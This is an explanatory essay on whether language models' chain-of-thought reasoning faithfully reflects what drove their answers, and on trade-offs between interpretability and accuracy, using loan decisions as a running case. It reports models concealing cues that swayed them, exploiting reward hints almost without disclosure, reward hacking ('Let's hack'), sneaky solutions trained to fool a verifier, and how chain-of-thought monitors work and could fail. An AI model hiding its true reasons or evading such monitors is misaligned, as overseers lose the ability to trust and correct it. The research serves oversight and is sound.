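In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought would mention an irrelevant cue that had demonstrably changed its answer. They added such cues to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and put the questions to models such as GPT-3.5. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues included sample questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, and suggestions attributed to an authority. The models moved towards the cued answers, but their reasoning justified those answers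 without mentioning the cues.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example from a later version of the test. A model correctly answers that the people once known as the temple-mound builders were the Mississippian culture. When the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches to Hohokam. In one response, it writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it says that the Hohokam are associated with the temple-mound builders, without mentioning the professor. Someone who read only the second response would think the model switched because it didn't know enough archaeology.

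The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* sets out the logic of Turpin and colleagues' test. If a cue changes a model's answer but leaves no trace in its reasoning, the stated reasoning alone did not produce the answer. Passing the test does not show that an explanation is faithful, because a model only has to mention one cue, whatever else it leaves out. The failure rate also does not apply to ordinary questions, since the researchers choose cues that they expect to change the answer. A few changes in answer are unrelated to the cue. Chua and Evans found that randomness or small differences in the prompt changed models' answers 1 to 5 percent of the time, compared with roughly 10 to 30 percent with a cue.

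Lanham and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, altered the reasoning instead of the question. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter language model trained as an assistant. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences. They then cut each chain short, first after one sentence, then after two, and so on, and each time asked the model to answer based on what was left.

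In a second test, another model added a mistake to one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In the television example, "24 percent" became "20 percent". The original model then calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent, so it had evidently used the altered text.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reliance score, cutting | Reliance score, mistakes |
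|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A reliance score of 0 would mean the answer never changed, however early the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted the mistake. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model also relied on its reasoning for logic questions, even though reasoning hardly improved its accuracy on them, so usefulness alone does not explain reliance.

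Lanham and colleagues also tested two other ways a model's written reasoning might improve its accuracy without explaining its answer. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come just from extra computing time. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the benefit did not depend on the exact phrasing.

These tests measure whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, while Turpin and colleagues measured whether that reasoning disclosed what influenced the answer. If the answer stays the same after every cut, the model did not need the text. The text could still be accurate, since people too can correctly describe a decision they have already made. If the answer changes, the text mattered, but a professor's opinion could have influenced all of it without being mentioned. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had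 no independent record of the model's real reasoning to compare with the text.

### Does reasoning become less faithful as models grow?

Lanham and colleagues then compared assistants with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters on a simpler measure, how often a model's answer differs with and without a chain of thought. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight sets of questions, and more often than every other model on six. The models smaller than it gained little or nothing from reasoning. On addition problems, models changed their answers less often as they grew larger and as the sums became easier.

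They suggested from these results that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a smaller model. That implies that increasing a model's size directly makes its explanations worse, but the measure may not support that conclusion.

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models. They found similar patterns in some families, but the model size at which reliance began to fall varied. In the Pythia family, reliance peaked at about 1 billion parameters. In Meta's Llama 2 family, it was already lower in the larger models than in the smallest, which has 7 billion parameters.

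They also noticed that weak models often favour one letter. A model that nearly always picks "A" will give the same answer with and without reasoning, although it has not solved anything in advance. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the original score by the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter after someone shuffles the options:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

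Suppose a weak model and a capable model both keep the same answer 90 percent of the time. When the answer options are shuffled, the weak model still picks the same letter 90 percent of the time, so it scores 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The capable model follows the correct option to its new position, so with four options it picks the same letter about 25 percent of the time and scores 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. The capable model's higher score is supposed to mean that its reasoning is less faithful.

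After this correction, the small models looked much more faithful, but differences in accuracy accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the score, up from 2.5 percent. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure might reflect how good a model is at a task more than how faithful its reasoning is.

### Do reasoning models disclose what influenced them?

The models in these experiments wrote a few sentences when asked. Developers have since built reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write long chains of thought without being asked. They train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a reward, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

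Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. When the professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Google's reasoning model did so 68 percent of the time and Alibaba's 47 percent, while the best ordinary model did so 13 percent of the time. The models still almost never mentioned some cues. For example, hardly any model acknowledged that it had changed its answer because a user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?"

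One possible cause is that developers often train ordinary assistants with a reward model, a second model that scores whole responses, including any reasoning, by how much people would like them. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, and it gave higher scores to responses that hid the cue. DeepSeek, by contrast, mostly rewarded R1 for correct answers, regardless of the reasoning. This evidence is indirect, since companies do not publish their reward models.

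In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a broader test. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added six kinds of hint to exam and graduate-level science questions. The hints included an expert's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's data, and a message that gave the answer and said it came from unauthorised access. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reinforcement learning on correct answers at first made the models mention hints slightly more often, but then stopped helping. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

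Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's test, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and his criteria were broader. The model may also have changed. Grading the same runs by a different method raised the overall rate to 82.6 percent, so no single percentage can measure how faithful a model is.

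How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged hints from supposedly unauthorised sources 79.4 percent of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer earlier only 35.5 percent of the time.

Young's most troubling result for anyone who has to explain a decision is that models often acknowledged the hint in the chain of thought but not in the final answer, which is normally all a loan applicant would see. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases and found that 55.4 percent mentioned the hint only in the reasoning and 11.8 percent did not mention it at all.

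Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think these tests are too strict. A network does many things in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They studied three small models on which the hint test classified at least 80 percent of the reasoning as unfaithful. They also used another test, which makes a model unlearn one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. In two of the three models, usually at least half of the supposedly unfaithful chains they could examine contained a step that mattered by this second test.

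They also generated many responses to each question. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor's hint reached nearly 90 percent. This is weaker support than it sounds, because if a model mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of its responses, independently each time, about 89 percent of sets of 16 would contain a mention, but someone who read a single response would usually not see one. For hints hidden in the question's data or marked with black squares, generating more responses hardly raised the chance of a mention.

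### Useful without being complete

An incomplete chain of thought can still reveal what a model is doing. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) and proposed that developers use automated monitors to flag signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks had sometimes written explicit phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought.

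Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write down the reasoning that matters. It may tend to think out loud, a tendency that future training could weaken, or it may need to because the task is too hard otherwise. While a model computes one token, information moves only forwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only through a token the model has written. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers allow therefore has to pass through the text.

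This does not guarantee that people can understand the text, though models currently tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing. Korbak and colleagues call this advantage fragile. The reasoning could drift away from readable English if developers use more reinforcement learning or reward its style or length. New designs might let models reason at length in numbers instead of words. Even now, harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe, because some harmful actions may require little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how informative the reasoning is, publish the results and consider them before releasing a model.

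METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the argument from necessity a month later in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. Its researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten, and added a clue to the answer. A correct answer meant the model had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles the models could solve only by writing out steps.

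METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. In METR's illustration, a model given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is invented, but the reasoning counts as faithful because it shows the calculation. By this standard, METR found only three possibly unfaithful cases among 21,272 in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. When METR required the model to mention the clue, models did so unreliably, even with complex clues.

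A detector based on OpenAI's o3 then read the problem and the reasoning, without the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the cases with a clue and 96.2 percent of those without. Even when the clue was trivial and the models often failed to mention it, the detector caught about 99 percent of cases. However, METR had to use what it called a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues, which they otherwise mostly ignored.

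If a lender's model relied on something improper in 1 percent of 10,000 decisions, a detector with these rates would catch 99 of the 100 improper decisions but also flag about 376 proper ones, so roughly four in five flags would be wrong. The detector would be accurate enough to choose files for a person to review, but not to tell an applicant why the model refused her.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested usefulness more directly, by asking whether a model's explanation helps others predict its behaviour. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient and explains why. A second model then predicts the diagnosis for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

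$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain was between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that gave the same answer, even stronger models. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack.

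But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five models that made predictions. GPT-5.2, for instance, was asked to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose to stay on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, so the stated principle, though it sounded reasonable, was evidently not what decided the case.

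### Larger models, longer reasoning and more training

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found a way to measure how much a model relies on its written reasoning, using a task where every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D. The model receives a list of swaps and writes down the contents of all the boxes after each one. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B, A, C, D. Xin might replace that line with C, A, B, D before the model continues. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written line will write C, A, D, B, while one that ignores it will write the correct result, B, A, D, C.

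| Qwen3 model | Follows the altered line | Solves two swaps without writing | Solves four or more without writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 14 billion | nearly 100% | 58% | 4% |

A random guess would be right about 4 percent of the time. Larger models also relied more on the text in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Size mattered mainly because larger models were better at the task, and equally capable models from different families relied on the text to a similar degree. But among capable models, the trend persisted when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct before the change.

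This result and the apparently opposite one from Lanham and colleagues both fit the argument from necessity. Larger models need written steps less for problems they can solve without writing them out, such as easy science questions, and use them more consistently for problems they can't. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning, possibly because they could reason internally or had memorised answers. Xin reports that on MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark, more capable models were generally harder to monitor, but less so when the decisive factors shaped the intermediate steps.

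How well reasoning text explains an answer therefore depends on how hard the task is for the particular model, and model size has no fixed effect. The largest model in Xin's experiment, with 14 billion parameters, already solved most two-swap problems without writing out its reasoning. As newer models solve more problems this way, their written reasoning about any given task may become less informative.

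The loan decision is probably a bad case for this kind of explanation. A capable model needs hardly any steps to count missed payments against an applicant, so its written reasoning could have no effect on the decision. That reasoning would be better evidence of how the model decided if it had to work out from two years of bank statements whether the applicant could afford the repayments. Staff could also check those calculations themselves.

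A model's size doesn't reliably predict how much it discloses either. Young found almost no relationship between the number of parameters a model uses per token and how often it acknowledged hints. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to improve in Gemma 3, but they saw no clear trend among proprietary models.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In Anthropic's 2025 test, chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Young found no consistent relationship across models, and Mayne and colleagues found that increasing a model's reasoning effort had limited benefit. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) report in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that a late 2025 OpenAI study identified length as an important factor. But their own experiments suggest that letting a model write more during training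 can make its reasoning less informative even as its answers improve.

Xiong and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning and regularly tested how well a monitor, another model, could tell from their reasoning whether a hint had influenced their answers. The score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of other answers that it correctly clears, so catching 80 percent and clearing 90 percent would give 0.72. With a broad mixture of training tasks, the score rose by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. With mathematics alone, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. The gains seemed to come from more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt rather than from greater reliance on the reasoning.

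Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models on solving mathematics problems and classifying texts as positive or negative. Individual reasoning steps mattered more in OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason through reinforcement learning, than in general-purpose models, where fewer than 18 percent of steps were necessary. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers reliably made the reasoning matter more to the answer and easier to check only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

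Developers can also train models directly to produce informative reasoning. In October 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable* reported a method that made models' behaviour on three safety benchmarks easier to predict from their chains of thought. The method did not involve telling the models which behaviour a monitor would look for.

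## Does a more explainable model have to be less capable?

A model trained to be easier to explain may be less accurate, need more computing power, take more of its engineers' time, or reach its users later. Many developers have treated these four separate drawbacks as one, assuming that such a model will be worse at its job. The drawbacks are often small for structured data, such as a loan file with a few dozen entries, but some are very large for open-ended language.

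### The defence department's chart

The best-known picture of the trade-off comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Its 2016 call for proposals for an explainable AI programme included a chart that plotted the performance of various methods against their explainability. Neural networks were at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees were at the explainable but less accurate end. In 2019, Gunning and Aha printed a version of the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* and called it "notional".

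DARPA paid eleven teams to develop explainable systems. It wanted to give future developers better options, whether they cared more about performance or explanations, and did not set out to test whether the trade-off was real. Some teams modified neural networks, some improved readable models, and others built approximate explanations of opaque models.

By the time the programme ended in 2021, its leaders were less sure of the trade-off. In a retrospective that year, they reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. Training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information about what to learn, which can help it represent the world better. They added that explainability may not always improve performance, and that researchers still had to work out when it does.

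About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, according to DARPA slides from July 2021 on the National Academies website. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. These findings don't show how much accuracy an explainable model would lose.

### Rudin's case for simple models

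Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the chart is misleading. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects that it isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She calls it a "myth" that more interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as income and missed payments. She argues that simple methods usually do about as well as complex ones on such data once it is properly prepared.

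Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 items of information. Rudin reports that three rules do about as well on records from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The length of the COMPAS form also makes errors more likely. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries at random, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

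COMPAS is weaker evidence about machine learning than it may seem. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. The example therefore compares a readable model with a secret one, not with a neural network. Rudin does cite other work in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about as accurately as readable ones.

Rudin accepts that simplicity can cost accuracy. The method behind the three rules looks for the list of rules that minimises

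$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ at 0.01, the method adds a rule only if it reduces error by at least 1 percentage point. Suppose three rules misclassify 34 percent of cases and ten rules misclassify 31 percent. The total is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 for three rules and 0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41 for ten, so the method selects the three rules even though they misclassify more cases.

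In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish a readable model from the smallest possible one. They say that very small models nearly always lose some accuracy, but that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Many different models often come close to the lowest possible error on the same structured data, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is readable.

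They also argue that readable models can become more accurate over time. Tests of accuracy usually keep the data fixed, but an engineer who understands a model may notice errors in the data. Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's power grid from records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. The methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on fixed data, but her team improved its predictions much more by reading the results, correcting the data and trying again.

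### How often readable models keep up

Larger comparisons mostly support Rudin on structured data. Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge describe a study in which a more explainable model could replace an opaque one with no loss of accuracy on almost 70 percent of nearly 100 standard datasets. They also mention a simple model of loan default that lost just under 1 percent in accuracy.

Some of the best readable models, such as explainable boosting machines, extend the idea of a scorecard. An explainable boosting machine learns a curve for each feature instead of using fixed points, then adds up the values, often with extra terms for pairs of features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, and explainable boosting machines were one of the two best for predicting quantities. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive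 Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), they ranked ahead of XGBoost, a powerful method that combines many decision trees, on one collection of datasets.

Averages can hide large failures on individual datasets, though. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets, using a score where 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression, a simple weighted sum much like a scorecard, scored 0.701 and XGBoost scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost scored 0.942. Most of that gap came from choosing the wrong readable model, since a single decision tree scored 0.844. But the best readable model, a specially designed neural network, still scored 0.878, below XGBoost.

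*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives a general reason for such gaps. Models that add up separate effects do well on many tabular datasets, especially small ones, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features.

A model can also count as readable even when people cannot interpret some of its parts. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that the terms for pairs of features often have such irregular shapes that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each term to a simple hill shape. On six datasets, it matched standard models without pair terms and came close to those with them. Some of the accuracy that researchers credit to readable models may therefore depend on parts that are not very readable.

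### Do people understand simple models better?

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested both accuracy and understanding on two public-policy tasks. One was to find Portuguese students who were likely to fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to find houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

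They trained three kinds of opaque model and four kinds of readable one. They assumed that schools and assessors could reach only a quarter of cases, so they also measured precision in the top quarter, which is the share of the highest-ranked 25 percent that the model had identified correctly.

| Task | Measure | Best opaque model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
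| Students | Precision in the top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses | Overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses | Precision in the top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Judged by overall accuracy, the more readable model seems almost as good as the less readable one, but it would be considerably worse for the assessors. A quarter of the 21,613 houses in the data is about 5,400, so a difference of 7 percentage points means the less readable model would choose about 380 more houses correctly.

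To measure how well people understood the models, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person used one opaque and one readable model, in random order. For each model, they predicted its output for a particular student or house and named its most important feature overall. They always saw a general list of important features. For the readable model they also saw its formula or tree diagram, and for the opaque model some of them saw a SHAP explanation.

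On average, opaque and readable models showed no statistically significant difference on either task, and people found the readable models more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often assumed that the feature at the top was the most important, even when it was not.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a tree diagram will help a busy teacher, but they are weaker evidence that opaque models are equally explainable. A person can guess a model's output without knowing why the model produced it, and some participants misunderstood the question about the most important feature. The opaque model participants used was a random forest, which scored 0.78 on precision for houses, the same as the decision tree. XGBoost scored 0.85, but the study did not test whether people could understand it.

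### Why language is different

Rudin's argument and Bell and colleagues' experiment both depend on tables in which every column means something by itself. In text, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, as in "not good". A model could handle that pair with an extra term, but a contract or a conversation contains far too many combinations for this to work.

Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage on images, sound and text. They argue that developers can make these networks interpretable without losing accuracy. But their evidence comes largely from image recognition, where a model chooses from a fixed list of labels and can show similar parts of other pictures to explain its choice. A request for a summary or a letter has no fixed list of possible answers.

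A fair test on open-ended language would need a readable model that writes, translates and summarises about as well as leading language models. No such model has been available, so neither side of the debate has been able to run this test. Researchers have instead made language models more readable in various ways and measured any resulting loss in capability.

### Removing most of the connections

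Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by removing most of the connections inside small models. A weight sets the strength of a connection, so a weight of zero means no connection. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. The models learned only from Python code.

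The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One was whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used an automatic search to look for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The search switched components off by fixing them at their average activity, while keeping the average error at a set limit, equivalent to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86 percent. The remaining components were the circuit, and the researchers measured its size by counting the connections between them.

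The circuit for quotation marks had 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another distinguished single marks from double, and an attention head carried this information to the end of the text. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance, which is evidence that the model used it.

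One of the explanations also let researchers predict a model's mistakes. The model determined how to close a list by averaging a signal about brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this signal, and the model did close long lists incorrectly. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparsity and size had different effects:

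| Change | Ability to predict code | Size of circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |

Making a model of fixed size more readable therefore made it less capable. But a larger model with the same number of connections was both more readable and more capable, because there were more places to put those connections.

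The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Much of the difference arises because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the weights in sparse models are scattered. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else.

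A developer with a fixed budget would therefore get a much weaker model. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. Explaining the circuits by hand was also slow. Each of the three they explained took a researcher about a day, even though they had chosen ones that looked simple.

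The gain in readability seems to extend beyond small circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could interpret a substantial share of the remaining weights one by one, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

Developers may not have to accept the full loss of capability. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with translations between them. When they changed a sparse model's record of the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. This result was preliminary and came from tiny models. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary models already have one main function, developers may be able to interpret those models without sparse training.

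### Running a model on its own explanation

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that split a model's activity into labelled features, do not change the original model, so a lender could use one to study its language model without losing accuracy. The model loses accuracy when researchers replace the activity in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth as much computation.

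Most users would never run this weaker version. The gap measures how much useful information the list of features leaves out, which may include the reason for a particular answer. Anyone who wanted to be sure the model relied only on the listed features would have to run the weaker version and accept its mistakes.

### Training for answers that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, but people with limited time found the solutions harder to judge.

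The researchers then added a smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained the larger model to play a helpful role, in which it was rewarded most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded most for incorrect solutions that did so. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. Without the sneaky solutions, a verifier that accepted everything would have looked successful.

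Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and people got better at judging them. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, even though the model was trained only against the verifier. The final model was more accurate than before this training, but less accurate than the one rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax".

The tax comes from making solutions legible, so that a reader can check whether they are right. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, which accounts for how the model found the solution. A model could guess an answer and then write a proof that a reader can check. For a sum, that may be all anyone needs. A refused loan applicant needs more, because no calculation can prove that she would have failed to repay, and she wants to know what actually counted against her. The method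 would also be difficult to apply to loans because it relied on problems with known answers.

### Building in concepts

Other developers design the model to base its decisions on named concepts. In a concept bottleneck, a network might first score a loan file for "missed payments" and "steady income", and then combine the scores in a simple weighted sum, which is as easy to read as a scorecard. But the model cannot use important information that is missing from the named concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as one reason strict bottlenecks often reduce accuracy.

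The loss in capability is easier to avoid when the model only has to classify text. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) report in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that their models matched ordinary ones at classification and sometimes beat them. They describe writing text as harder, because a short list of concepts cannot cover everything a writer might need to say.

In August 2026, the developer Guide Labs published the most ambitious attempt so far, an 8-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the model uses a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a separate channel for information those concepts don't cover. The score for each possible next token is the exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the extra channel. A developer can strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

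Guide Labs trained two types of language model, each with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computing power that varied a thousandfold. The layer made the models slightly worse, but the difference did not grow as the models got larger, and Guide Labs' measures of interpretability improved with scale. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger sparse models can be more readable, and is further evidence that size alone does not make models opaque.

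Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing. Because Steerling-8B had less training, the gap can't be attributed to interpretability alone. No one has shown that the gap stays this small in models as large as the leading ones. Much of the difficulty was in engineering, because Guide Labs could find no suitable library of concepts and had to build a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text.

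The exact sum also covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, still determines which concepts apply, and some of the prediction goes through the channel without named concepts. If the model wrote "refuse", a lender could see that a concept such as financial distress had raised the score for that word. The lender would need other methods to find out why the model had detected financial distress in the file.

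### When a small model is the better choice

Engineering time and delay may matter more to an ordinary organisation than accuracy and computing, which are easy to measure. Rudin says that building a readable model takes experts who know the subject and can define "readable" for it, and that many organisations have none. The search for the simplest possible model can also be slow, although Rudin's three rules took less than a minute to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods designed to produce models with the fewest parts took significantly longer to train.

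Readable models also delay projects because, according to Rudin and colleagues, people who build them invariably discover faults in their data and have to fix them before release. An opaque model trained on the same data would have the same faults, but its developers might release it without noticing them.

A small readable model is usually the better choice when an organisation has one well-defined question, meaningful data and a decision with serious consequences. Credit scoring, many medical risk scores and predictions of rearrest fit this description. Lenders also often have a legal duty to give reasons. Rudin suggested that anyone who introduces an opaque model for such a decision should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. A lender can make this comparison itself, provided it measures what matters in practice. Two models with the same overall accuracy can differ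 a great deal in the cases an organisation acts on, as the tax assessors' case shows.

Readability matters less when the stakes are low, as in advertising, or when a person can easily check and correct the result. A small model is not a realistic option for drafting letters, translating or answering unpredictable questions.

Some tasks can use both a language model and a readable model. Singh and colleagues suggest that language models can help people build readable models, and a lender could also divide the work on each application between the two. A language model would extract the applicant's income and missed payments from two years of bank statements, staff would check these figures against the statements, and a scorecard would make the decision. The language model could still misread a document, but the applicant could see the figures and dispute them, and the scorecard would not award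 points for good English.

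## What did companies offer when they could not explain their models?

A lender that wants a language model to read bank statements usually pays to use one on a provider's servers. It sends text and gets text back, but it doesn't get a copy of the model. Many of the methods researchers use to explain an output require more access than the lender has.

| Way of explaining a refusal | What it requires | Can a paying customer use it? |
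|---|---|---|
| Change the file and ask again | Repeated access to the same model | Yes, until the provider changes the model |
| Hide parts of the text and score the effect | Hundreds or thousands of runs, preferably with token probabilities | Usually, at a price |
| Read the model's reasoning | The full chain of thought | Only if the provider shows it |
| Switch neurons off | Parameters and internal activity | No |
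| Trace the answer to training examples | Parameters and training data | No |

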